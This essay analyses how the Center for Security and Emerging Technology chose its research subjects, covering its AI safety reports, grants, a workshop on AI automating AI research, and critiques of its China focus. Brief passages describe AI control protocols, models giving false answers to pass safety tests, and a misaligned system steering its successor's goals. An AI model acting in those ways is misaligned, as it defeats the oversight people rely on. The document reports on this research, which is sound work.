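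Two of the ten research areas on CSET's website in September 2026 covered safety in part, though none had "safety" in its name. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Governance team published work on how AI causes harm and on competing plans for governing frontier AI. The CyberAI team studied frontier models, including those whose developers release the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. In a 2026 job advertisement, CSET also listed the ways AI can fail in cybersecurity among that team's subjects.

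A third team, Peer Watch, has written several reports about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The reports cover China's pursuit of AGI and the threat to American leadership, so a search of CSET's publications for "AGI" would overstate how much the center has written about losing control of such a system.

### Accidents with fragile systems

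CSET's basic introduction to the subject is *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series that the machine learning researcher Tim Rudner and Toner began in 2021. They divided safety problems into three kinds:

- **Robustness:** a system works well under normal conditions but fails when it meets something unlike its training data.
- **Specification:** a system does what its designers literally asked for, which differs from what they wanted.
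- **Assurance:** people can't understand or monitor a system well enough to notice a problem and step in.

Misalignment is mainly a specification problem. A program that learns to win a boat race by circling to collect bonus points has this problem, and so would a much more capable system that pursued the wrong goal in the real world.

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) used the same three kinds of failure to describe what might go wrong as machine learning spread to power plants, hospitals, financial markets and weapons. They called the technology "powerful in many ways, but profoundly fragile in others". Most of their examples were hypothetical, because few serious accidents had happened yet.

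In one scenario, an American missile defense system mistakes glare for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. China's early-warning radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, thinking they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The system's mistake is a failure of robustness, which becomes a disaster because two rival states are ready to fire at short notice. Open Philanthropy had described a very similar danger in 2019, when it warned about accidents and hasty first strikes.

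Arnold and Toner recommended that governments collect and share information about accidents and near misses, pay for safety research, develop standards and testing methods, and cooperate with other countries. These measures are better suited to failures caused by unreliability than to those caused by a system competently pursuing the wrong goal. Better engineering should make unreliability rarer over time, but a system with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. An accident database also helps only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

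CSET has made modest use of its data methods in this work. In 2022 Toner and Ashwin Acharya used the Map of Science to find research on three safety subjects: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers) and reward learning (teaching a system what people want). They identified eight research clusters with a substantial amount of such work. A map like this helps officials find out which groups are working on a problem and whether they read one another's papers.

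Researchers can also use CSET's classifier for AI safety papers to count them by year and country, but small categories are hard to count accurately. If 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety, a classifier that finds 1,600 of them and mislabels only 1 percent of the other 98,000 will also include 980 wrong ones. The resulting count of 2,580 will be 29 percent too high, and 38 percent of the papers counted will be about something else.

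Even an accurate count would measure only published effort. If safety papers tripled while AI papers quadrupled, safety research would grow but its share of AI research would fall. Neither figure would show whether anyone had solved the problems. A company may keep its tests of dangerous behavior private, and a country with few safety papers may still have strict rules. Many papers on fooling image classifiers would also be little evidence of whether people can control an advanced agent, although both subjects come under AI safety.

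### Harm, probability and control

CSET's later safety publications rely more on real cases. In late 2025 CSET published an analysis of reported AI incidents that identified six mechanisms by which AI causes harm. CSET argued that different mechanisms need different remedies, so no single safeguard is enough. Incident reports are good evidence about harms that have already happened, but much weaker evidence about a system capable enough to escape control, because the first such incident might also be the worst.

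Proposals for dealing with such systems therefore depend on assumptions. In November 2025 Mina Narayanan and three colleagues compared five American proposals for governing AI, from industry, academia, civil society, and state and federal government, and identified what would have to be true for each to work. A plan that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, for instance, assumes that the tests can find those abilities. Knowing these assumptions helps an official who can't yet tell which forecast is right, since a policy that would work under several forecasts is safer than one that depends on a single forecast.

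A report that CSET published in mid-2026 deals with the uncertainty directly. Officials often ask experts for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, although there is little data or detailed theory to base an answer on. The report recommends using two numbers, called belief and plausibility, in place of one. In the standard mathematics, belief is the weight of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the weight of the evidence against it:

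Plausibility of a claim = 1 − belief in its opposite

Suppose an expert thinks that 10 percent of the weight of evidence points to a catastrophe, 30 percent points to safety, and 60 percent supports neither. The expert's belief in catastrophe is then 10 percent, and its plausibility is 70 percent, the share that does not point to safety. If asked for a single probability, this expert might say 25 percent, but so might another with strong evidence for exactly that figure. Reporting both belief and plausibility distinguishes the two experts, because the second expert's numbers would both be close to 25 percent.

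This shows how much is unknown but doesn't reduce it. The expert still has to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence. An official who hears "between 10 and 70 percent" has to decide how to act on a wide range, and people who favor opposite policies could each quote the end that suits them.

*AI Control: How to Make Use of Misbehaving AI Agents*, a blog post by Kendrea Beers and Cody Rushing, may be the CSET publication most directly about misalignment. AI control means setting up safeguards that assume a model may be working against its users. For example, a company might have a weaker but more trusted model check the code that a stronger one writes. The aim is to limit the damage if the stronger model's goals are wrong, without having to make them right. CSET published the post in Chinese in November 2025, though its translation program rarely translates into Chinese.

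### Paying outside researchers

CSET has also paid others to study the technical side of safety. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes a program that funds outside technical teams, in contrast to the center's usual practice of doing its own research. Toner directs it. It covers four subjects:

- ways to assure that general-purpose AI systems are safe to use in settings their developers can't fully predict
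- tools that let outsiders examine a company's AI without exposing private data or trade secrets
- the risks and regulation of frontier AI
- ways to keep unauthorized people from obtaining or using advanced models

The program's page names nine grants:

| Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|
| Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford University | progress and outlook for the reliability of AI systems |
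| Python Software Foundation | reporting of security incidents in a public library of Python software |
| OpenMined | support for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes |
| Center for AI Safety | measuring and reducing deception by AI |
| Peter Henderson, Princeton University | safety of different ways of releasing models |
| Tim Rudner, New York University | measuring uncertainty in large language models |
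| Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, Stanford University | the access that auditors need to frontier models |
| Partnership on AI | a framework for monitoring AI agents in use |
| Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, University of California, Berkeley | thresholds for intolerable risk from frontier AI |

The grant on deception is the most closely related to misalignment. A model that gives false answers to hide what it is doing can pass a safety test it should fail, so nobody can trust the other tests without a way to detect deception. The grants on reliability, uncertainty, monitoring and risk thresholds would help with both misaligned and merely faulty systems. The Python grant concerns ordinary software security.

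CSET's *Call for research ideas* on AI assurance offered up to $750,000 per project, to be spent over 6 to 24 months. Applicants began with a proposal of one or two pages. In May 2025, the funding directory Grantable gave the maximum as $1 million in *Foundational Research Grants*. The program's page does not give the amount of each award. At $1 million each, these nine grants would total $9 million, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET, and the true total is probably lower.

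The second call, CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* on frontier model releases, asked how developers should decide whether to make a model public. They can let people use it only through the company's servers, let customers adjust it, or publish the weights, which nobody can take back. CSET wanted methods for making this choice, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use), and ways to assess risks that have no track record. A third call, still in progress, concerns the risks of models that companies use internally.

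Grants had clear advantages over hiring. Research on what access auditors need requires an understanding of both machine learning and the law, a combination CSET would need for only one project. The Stanford grant funded a computer scientist and a law professor who already worked at the same university. A grant of $750,000 over two years is $375,000 a year, about the salaries of two CSET senior fellows at the top of their range. CSET also has no commitment to grant recipients after the money runs out.

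The drawback is that most of what the researchers learn stays with them. A congressional aide who wants to know whether a new model deceives its testers is likely to call someone in Washington, and a grantee elsewhere has no duty to answer. CSET could explain the grantees' papers, but someone who has run such tests can also recognize a misleading result from a company. The program suggests that CSET considered technical safety research important for policy but did not plan to make it a permanent in-house skill. That division of labor was reasonable while the subject was mostly academic, but less so once officials had to respond to new models every few months.

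### The workshop on automated AI research

In July 2025 CSET held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on whether AI could take over the work of improving AI. Participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026).

The participants included prominent people from both sides of the debate. Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress toward AI far more capable than people. Sayash Kapoor had co-written *AI as Normal Technology*, which forecasts slower progress. Discussions at the workshop led to an article that November in which members of the two camps described what they agreed on.

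The paper also shows how much CSET relied on outsiders for this subject. Of its 14 authors, only Toner, the research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer and a summer assistant, Evelyn Yee, were at CSET when it came out. Beers, who also co-wrote the post on AI control, had been there on a Horizon fellowship that ended in October 2025. Saif Khan, CSET's former chip specialist, had moved to the Institute for Progress. Others came from Microsoft, RAND's graduate school and Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI.

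Participants agreed that AI companies were already using their best models, often before release, to build better ones. A successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models. These anecdotes come from people skilled at using the models, and Toner and colleagues also cited a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

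The workshop identified two main dangers. First, people would understand less of the research as AI did more of it, and competition would discourage companies from stopping to check. Several participants stressed that a misaligned system could then use the research process for its own ends, for instance by shaping the goals of its successor. Second, faster progress would give researchers, officials and the public less time to notice a problem and respond.

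### Four models of how automation might go

The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works. Toner and her co-authors distinguished four:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. A gain in productivity of 20 percent grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more, while people's part in the work shrinks toward nothing.
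- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to keep the acceleration going.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, such as writing code, but the tasks it can't do hold back the whole process.
- **Expanding pie:** as AI takes over old tasks, researchers find that progress requires new ones that only people can do.

Whether the result is an explosion or a fizzle depends on whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. Suppose the first round of improvements makes research 20 percent faster. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 20, 10, 5 and so on, and the total never passes 40 percent. If each round instead adds 50 percent more than the one before, the gains are 20, 30, 45 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Someone who saw only the first round could not tell which series had begun.

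Amdahl's law comes from computer science, and it has a simple formula. If AI can speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, then

Overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even if it did that 80 percent instantly, research would go only five times as fast, so the remaining fifth of the work would matter more than any further improvement in the AI. People who expect an explosion reply that AI will soon learn to do the last fifth too, which the formula does not address.

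New evidence may not settle the argument, because each side can explain unexpected results in a way that fits its view. In 2025 models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. One side took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blamed the software around the model and expected someone to fix it soon. A rising share of automated tasks could mean that full automation is near, or that AI has run out of tasks that are easy to describe and grade. Toner and colleagues concluded that it might be hard to detect an explosion, or rule one out, in advance.

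Participants also disagreed about how good an AI that excelled at AI research would be at anything else. The answer depends partly on how much data a model needs to learn a new task, and partly on whether a field requires long series of real experiments, each designed in light of the last. Needing a lot of data and many experiments would delay a system's effects on medicine or manufacturing, which would give governments time to respond. If it needed little of either, it could have large effects almost as soon as it left the company.

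### What the workshop wanted to measure

Despite these doubts, the participants agreed that better information would help. They proposed 14 indicators and marked some as easy to collect now and some as especially valuable. Nine received at least one of these marks:

| Indicator | Easy to collect | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks that take people a long time | yes | yes |
| Measured pace of progress in AI research | yes | yes |
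| Impressions of researchers at AI companies | yes | yes |
| Benchmarks for software and hardware engineering | yes | |
| Benchmarks for conducting experiments | yes | |
| Gap between the models companies use internally and those they release | yes | |
| Success at "messy" tasks, with unclear goals or other people involved | | yes |
| Ability to pick up new facts and skills while working | | yes |
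| Size and difficulty of the tasks that companies give to AI | | yes |

The other five were benchmarks for coming up with ideas, benchmarks for directing research, spending patterns, hiring patterns, and changes in the kinds of work people do.

Benchmarks can give early warning, because a model usually has an ability before a company relies on it. But the authors knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or directing research, the last abilities AI would need for full automation. Data from inside companies reflect real use but arrive later, and employers may not want to share them. Hiring could be especially slow to change, since a company might stop relying on its researchers well before it stopped employing them.

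One of the three indicators with both marks, the impressions of researchers at AI companies, is also the least objective. These researchers see changes before anyone else, but they may be too enthusiastic about their own products, and some own shares in the company. Their impressions would be more useful if someone asked the same people the same questions every few months. CSET has run many surveys and could do this.

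The workshop's participants did not settle on strong recommendations, but they were most interested in transparency, because laws such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice called for little information from companies about automated research. Governments could require companies to disclose the main indicators, either publicly or in confidence, and protect employees who report dangerous but legal conduct. Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and her co-authors warned that a strict legal duty to disclose could make companies more careful about what they share, for example by giving their lawyers more say.

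Two of the paper's other options are familiar from CSET's work on China. Limits on computing power could slow competitors' attempts to automate AI research, and intelligence agencies could collect information about foreign companies beyond the reach of American disclosure rules. Concern about losing control of AI thus brought CSET back to chips and open-source monitoring, where it already had expertise. Neither measure would address a misaligned system at an American company, but the transparency rules might.

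The subject soon attracted much more attention. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responded to the letter with 23 policy recommendations, whereas the workshop paper had offered a loose set of options. CSET had chosen an important subject early, but a think tank that had hired CSET's former chip specialist produced the more detailed plan.

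### The frontier AI team

The workshop took place as CSET was deciding to do more work of this kind. Toner told ChinaTalk in fall 2025 that the center had done a lot of work on scaling (building larger models) and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but little on AGI. She said most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI would soon transform everything). She thought the gap between existing and hypothetical systems had narrowed enough in two years for CSET to study the subject with evidence. She preferred the term "frontier AI" because people disagree about what AGI means.

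On October 13, 2025, CSET began looking for someone to "help lead and coordinate" this research, with a deadline of November 10, according to Georgetown University's *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025). A later version of the advertisement, CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead*, sought someone to lead a new team and had no fixed deadline.

The team is to study what the most advanced models can do, how people use them, what risks they pose and how they might develop, including the prospects for superintelligence. CSET lists four subjects: Chinese frontier AI, increasingly capable agents, conflicting evidence about abilities and risks, and the computing power that frontier systems need. It also wants the team to explain why experts disagree, as the workshop did.

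Both versions of the advertisement list the same four kinds of useful expertise in different orders. The 2025 version put Chinese AI first and debates about safety, security and governance, including "loss of control risks", second. The later version puts those debates first and China last. CSET does not say that the order indicates priority, and a candidate still needs only one of the four. A specialist in Chinese AI policy with no background in misalignment could therefore get the job if they knew the frontier AI field well.

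The post was still open in early fall 2026, almost a year after the search began, and CSET was reviewing applications as they came in. The delay may be partly due to the change in the job, which in effect began a second search. Pay is another likely reason. The top salary of $190,000 is high for a think tank, but people who have trained or tested large models can also work for the companies that build them. People who need sponsorship to work in the United States are ineligible.

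CSET also advertised for research analysts in frontier AI, which it called a "new research area". It later closed that search and said it would contact selected candidates, so the team could have its first analysts before it has a leader to set their research strategy.

Until then, CSET's work on frontier AI comes from its other teams and from Toner. *When AI Builds AI* is the publication closest to what the new team is supposed to produce, but it came from a workshop held three months before CSET first advertised for a leader. In August 2026, TIME quoted Toner, who was by then running the whole center, in an article about the race to automate AI research (CSET, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, 2026).

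## Did the staffing determine the subjects?

A simple explanation for CSET's choice of subjects is that the center hired people who could analyze data and read Chinese, and they chose questions those skills could answer. On this account, they studied things they could count, such as papers, graduates and contracts, and this work took up time and money that might have gone to misalignment, where nobody could count AI systems that had escaped human control. CSET's long search for a frontier AI lead fits this explanation.

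The explanation combines two claims, that the staff's skills led them to their subjects and that CSET would have studied misalignment more with a different staff. The second is harder to prove, because a center without data scientists might have written about defense budgets rather than misalignment.

If the staffing explanation is right, new subjects should appear after CSET hires people suited to them, and the subjects should change when the staff does. Four rival explanations lead to different expectations:

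| Explanation | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| The staff's skills decided the subjects | Subjects appear after matching hires and change when those people leave |
| The founders chose the subjects and hired for them | Subjects appear in plans before CSET fills the posts |
| Officials asked about China | Subjects change when officials' questions change, even if the staff stays the same |
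| Early AI offered little evidence on misalignment | Work on it grows once researchers can observe the problem in real systems |
| Credibility in Washington required familiar subjects | CSET avoids misalignment, or presents it in military terms, until officials take it seriously |

### Plans and hires in 2019

CSET acquired its subjects and staff at almost the same time, in early 2019. Open Philanthropy's page explaining its grant lists Murdick and Hannas as team members and monitoring foreign technology as a goal, but it does not establish whether the staff or the goal came first.

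That July, Toner told Wiblin and Harris why CSET hired data scientists. The analysts would lead the research, and the data team would supply the data they needed. CSET hypothesized that published papers, job postings and investment records held insights that intelligence agencies had overlooked because these sources were public. This partly supports the staffing explanation. CSET was counting on a particular kind of evidence, and a center that expects to learn from publications and résumés will tend to ask about research and talent.

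The choice of AI itself looks more like a decision by the founders. They had considered biotechnology but left it to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, which they thought was already doing excellent work. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were other possibilities. Toner said the founders had looked for a technology that officials wanted to understand and that would have large effects within a few years. If AI lost its relevance, CSET could move to another technology. She did not mention the staff's skills as a reason.

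In September 2025 Toner told 80,000 Hours that CSET had begun by studying talent, data and computing power as the inputs to AI progress. That list comes from a theory of what drives AI. A team that chose subjects only to suit its data skills might well have left out chips, since the chip papers needed little from the data team. However, Toner was looking back after six years and may remember the plan as more orderly than it was.

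These two explanations are hard to separate because the founders were also the first staff. Matheny and Murdick had worked for the intelligence community's research agency, and Hannas had spent years following Chinese science. If they chose to monitor foreign technology because they already knew how, their skills determined the subject.

But CSET had someone who understood misalignment. Toner came from the AI safety community, and CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) calls her a driving force in its research agenda since its founding. She also sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for two years and was one of four members who voted in 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

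Other staff changed subjects when they needed to. Arnold wrote about immigration in 2019 and AI accidents in 2021, and Khan, a lawyer, became an expert on chips. Staff who could learn how lithography works could also have learned how an AI system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

CSET had limited capacity to conduct technical safety research. In July 2019 it was still looking for a full-time machine learning specialist. It asked two non-resident fellows at leading AI laboratories to look for "silly mistakes" in its work. Its leaders wanted technical knowledge mainly to advise and check their policy researchers.

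### What officials asked for

On June 7, 2019, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's progress in AI, advanced materials and new energy. In her opening statement, Commissioner Thea Lee said that China's efforts to gain a decisive advantage in these technologies "present a significant threat" (Lee 2019). She discussed jobs, military uses and American leadership, but not AI accidents.

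Three people from CSET testified, according to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*. Toner recommended immigration reform and work on technical standards. Jeff Ding said the United States had the advantage in foundational AI, while China had done comparatively well at adopting business applications. Elsa Kania, the third witness, studied the Chinese military.

The commission sent Toner questions before the hearing. She told Wiblin and Harris that the questions were so close to CSET's existing work that she took her answers from colleagues' draft reports. CSET therefore cannot have got those subjects from the hearing. It may have got them from earlier conversations with officials, since Toner said that such conversations drove many of the center's choices and that much of the interest was in competition with China.

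That interest was older than CSET. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, Toner traced part of it to the Pentagon's shift in attention from terrorism to powerful states, mainly China and Russia.

The hearing is still weak evidence of what officials in general wanted. Toner believed that Congress had created the commission around the time China joined the World Trade Organization, to look for risks in closer ties with China. A commission with that purpose would ask about Chinese competition whatever technology it was examining.

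A better test came in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, asked the public for advice on AI standards. CSET recommended technical standards for the safety and reliability of AI products, and a national facility to test the products. With the same staff but a different question, CSET wrote about safety. This was only one set of comments, and reliability standards address only part of misalignment. Still, the response is what one would expect if officials' questions shaped CSET's agenda, and the staffing explanation does not predict it.

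Officials' questions later changed. Toner told 80,000 Hours that AI became a major topic in Congress after the release of ChatGPT, and that concerns about superintelligence had become more common there in the six to twelve months before the interview. CSET held a workshop on automated AI research and sought a frontier AI lead during the same period.

Military officials' views had changed less. Toner said they still found the idea of AI acting as an independent agent "too sci-fi". She had recently worked on a CSET report about decision support systems, which help commanders choose what to do. The report covered what happens when such a system is used in a situation outside its training, a safety problem that officers could recognize in tools they were considering buying.

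Demand from officials explains CSET's agenda well but does little to justify it. Officials seldom ask about a danger that nobody has explained to them, so a center that waits for their questions leaves the explaining to others. Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET partly to make officials think about accidents.

### Whether there was anything to study

According to Wiblin and Harris, Toner also said that she read on weekends about AI that could reason about any subject as people do, but did not consider it in her day job. It was outside CSET's "wheelhouse" because the center worked on decisions that officials would face soon.

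She described the machine learning systems of 2019 as brittle, easy to fool and far from ready for a battlefield. A researcher examining them would have found many reliability failures and few signs of a system competently pursuing its own ends. The 2021 accident paper had much the same emphasis.

In an interview published by CSET when she became interim director in 2025, Toner said that researchers had once had to choose between concrete questions about basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but could now often do "concrete, grounded work on fairly advanced systems". The later growth in CSET's safety publications is consistent with this.

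But lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Before CSET opened, researchers had already seen simple programs, such as the boat-racing program, pursue the wrong goal. Policy research can also begin before there is much to observe. When Wiblin asked for a past success that CSET might learn from, Toner named RAND's work on nuclear deterrence in the early Cold War. RAND's analysts reasoned about a war between two nuclear powers, which had never happened.

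CSET could have reasoned about loss of control in the same way, although with less information than the analysts at RAND, who knew what a nuclear weapon was and roughly what it would do to a city. In 2019 nobody knew how an AI system capable of escaping human control would work, or whether anyone would build one soon.

### Reputation in Washington

CSET's leaders may also have thought that officials would not listen to a new organization that talked about AI escaping control. In 2019 Toner said people in Washington had a "healthy skepticism" about AI with general reasoning. Her advice on being taken seriously there included finding out what the other person wanted and helping them get it.

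She also told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people stop paying attention if they expect every paper to conclude that the risks are high and require severe measures. She said she enjoyed "translating" between people worried about existential risk in the San Francisco Bay Area and the more staid security community in Washington. Someone doing that might choose an example like the accident paper's story of a faulty missile defense system.

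No known statement from 2019 says that CSET put off studying misalignment to protect its reputation. Leaders with that motive would have had little reason to announce it, so the lack of a statement doesn't show whether they had it. Toner's 2025 remark also concerns predictable conclusions, not the choice of subject. A center could study misalignment regularly without always finding that the danger was high.

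The timing is also weak evidence. 2025 would have been a natural year to start if CSET had been waiting for the subject to become respectable, but officials were also asking more about it then, and researchers had better systems to examine.

### A team that is not "AGI-pilled"

The best evidence that staffing determined the subjects is Toner's remark to ChinaTalk in 2025 that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled". Fellows and team leaders propose most projects, and someone who doubts that AGI is near has little reason to propose a study of losing control of it. Staffing could therefore have affected the agenda without any order from the director.

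However, this argument is about the staff's beliefs, while the original claim was about their skills. Data scientists and philosophers alike may expect AGI within three years or think it impossible. Toner was also describing the staff of 2025, many of whom had joined long after CSET chose its first subjects.

She told 80,000 Hours that the field needed people who would take ideas such as human extinction seriously without having come from the community that developed them. She valued CSET because most people there did not share that community's assumptions. If earlier directors thought the same, the mix of beliefs among staff may have been partly deliberate.

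Toner also told ChinaTalk that frontier AI had become "amenable to CSET's evidence-based methods". This supports the lack-of-evidence explanation, because the systems had changed, but it also supports the staffing explanation, because CSET's methods determined how much evidence was enough. Philosophers and theoretical computer scientists could have started years earlier with arguments and mathematical models. CSET had hired people who worked from data and documents, so it had to wait for something they could examine.

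CSET held its frontier AI workshop before it advertised for a frontier AI lead, so it chose the subject before hiring for it, contrary to what the staffing explanation predicts. CSET's leaders could choose a new subject without the staff for it, but they needed outsiders to do much of the work, including writing most of the workshop paper.

The dated evidence therefore suggests that CSET chose its early subjects mainly because of its founders' plan and officials' questions. The limited evidence on misalignment made it easier to leave that subject out. Staffing had more effect on how CSET studied a subject, as its use of the Map of Science for safety research suggests, and on how quickly it could take up another. The claim that data and China work displaced misalignment remains unproven, because nobody has shown that CSET turned down safety projects to make room for that work.

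### Matheny at RAND

RAND is a rough comparison because it has shared a leader and a funder with CSET but has different staff. Matheny became RAND's president in 2022, and under him it took up AGI, a subject that CSET had mostly left alone. In 2025 Toner told ChinaTalk she was glad that RAND was "now researching AGI".

This one comparison cannot show whether CSET's staff had been the obstacle, because much else differed. ChatGPT came out four months after Matheny took over at RAND, and officials' interest in advanced AI rose soon afterward. RAND is also much larger, so it could add a subject without giving up another. Matheny may have hired new people for the work, in which case the subject came before the staff. A better test would compare several think tanks that faced the same questions from officials in the same years but employed different kinds of people.

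### Does measuring the rivalry feed it?

Some critics think CSET encouraged the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned against. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claims that think tanks linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available, used their access to the Biden White House to promote hostility to China and present AI as a new arms race. The article's photograph shows Anna Puglisi, a CSET senior fellow, testifying at a Senate hearing on American competitiveness in AI.

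Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists CSET, RAND and Eric Schmidt among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The administration came to see AI as a race and used chips to slow China down.

Analysts who count papers, graduates and contracts by country could contribute to such a race by showing officials which country is ahead. Officials who see their country falling behind may spend more and have less patience for safety checks, and the other government may then respond to the spending.

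Toner described a similar cycle on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The Obama administration published papers on AI in 2016, which seem to have helped prompt China's national AI plan of 2017. Americans then worried that China had a strategy and the United States did not. Toner called this "a little bit farcical". CSET did not exist when the cycle began, which shows that governments can alarm each other without its figures.

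Some of CSET's figures made China look stronger than the evidence justified, notably its estimate of military AI spending and its headline on doctorates. But its figures on how many foreign graduates stay in the United States suggested an American advantage, and Toner told the commission that the competition for AI talent was America's to lose.

She also disputed the popular idea that China's large population and weak privacy rules gave it a decisive advantage in data. She told Wiblin and Harris that consumer records can help a company recommend products, but most military systems need other kinds of data. She said the United States had a "massive lead" in satellite and drone imagery.

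CSET's researchers rejected the language of an arms race from the start. Kania called the idea "really wrong and misleading" on the Future of Life Institute podcast, because AI is a general technology whose economic effects might matter more than its military ones in the near term. Toner thought electricity was a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because it makes sense to ask how many warheads a country has, but not whether its army "has" electricity. In 2025 she still objected to the word "race", according to highlights published by Wiblin, because a race has a finish line and it is not clear that competition in AI has one.

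These statements are good evidence against the charge that CSET set out to promote a race. The earliest come from its first year, before the critics wrote, and Toner made some of her arguments to a commission that regarded China as a threat. But people can reject the idea of an arms race and still encourage competition. In the same podcast, Kania said the United States had not recognized the competitive challenge from China.

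Toner's case against broad controls is also only a partial answer, because she was arguing against restricting people and ideas, while CSET's chip researchers recommended restricting machines. In 2019 she pointed out that American law can treat a foreigner's work in an American laboratory as an export, so controls on AI research could shut out the immigrants on whom that research depends.

Toner defended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 80,000 Hours by asking what the other country would do instead. A ban on selling light bulbs would fail because anyone can supply them, which is not true of the most advanced lithography machines. She thought the equipment controls had done little to antagonize China, because by 2015 its government already assumed that the United States would try to cut it off. She was less sure about the controls on chips. Toner was judging a policy that her own organization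 had helped to develop, and no one can observe how China would have behaved without it.

Toner also acknowledged that the government had never settled on a purpose for the chip controls. Officials first spoke of military uses and human rights abuses, then of China's ability to build very advanced AI. Later, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market. Toner thought this confusion was possible partly because "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on. CSET had shown officials where China was vulnerable, but it could not control what they used the information for. Toner told ChinaTalk that American AI companies now use the rivalry with China to argue for faster data center permits and against regulation.

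CSET's last defense is that it has no house view. Its researchers are free to disagree even on contentious questions, and in the interview with CSET, Toner praised Murdick for maintaining that culture. This answers the charge that the center imposes a hostile line on its staff, but not the criticism about emphasis, because an organization can be neutral in every report and still influence policy through the questions it studies most often.

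CSET's replies therefore answer the criticism except for the part about its balance of subjects. In its first years, CSET gave officials far more help in judging who was ahead in AI than in understanding how AI could go wrong. Officials would probably have worried about China without CSET, and its figures may have corrected some of their exaggerated fears, but no one has measured whether its reports made them more or less alarmed.
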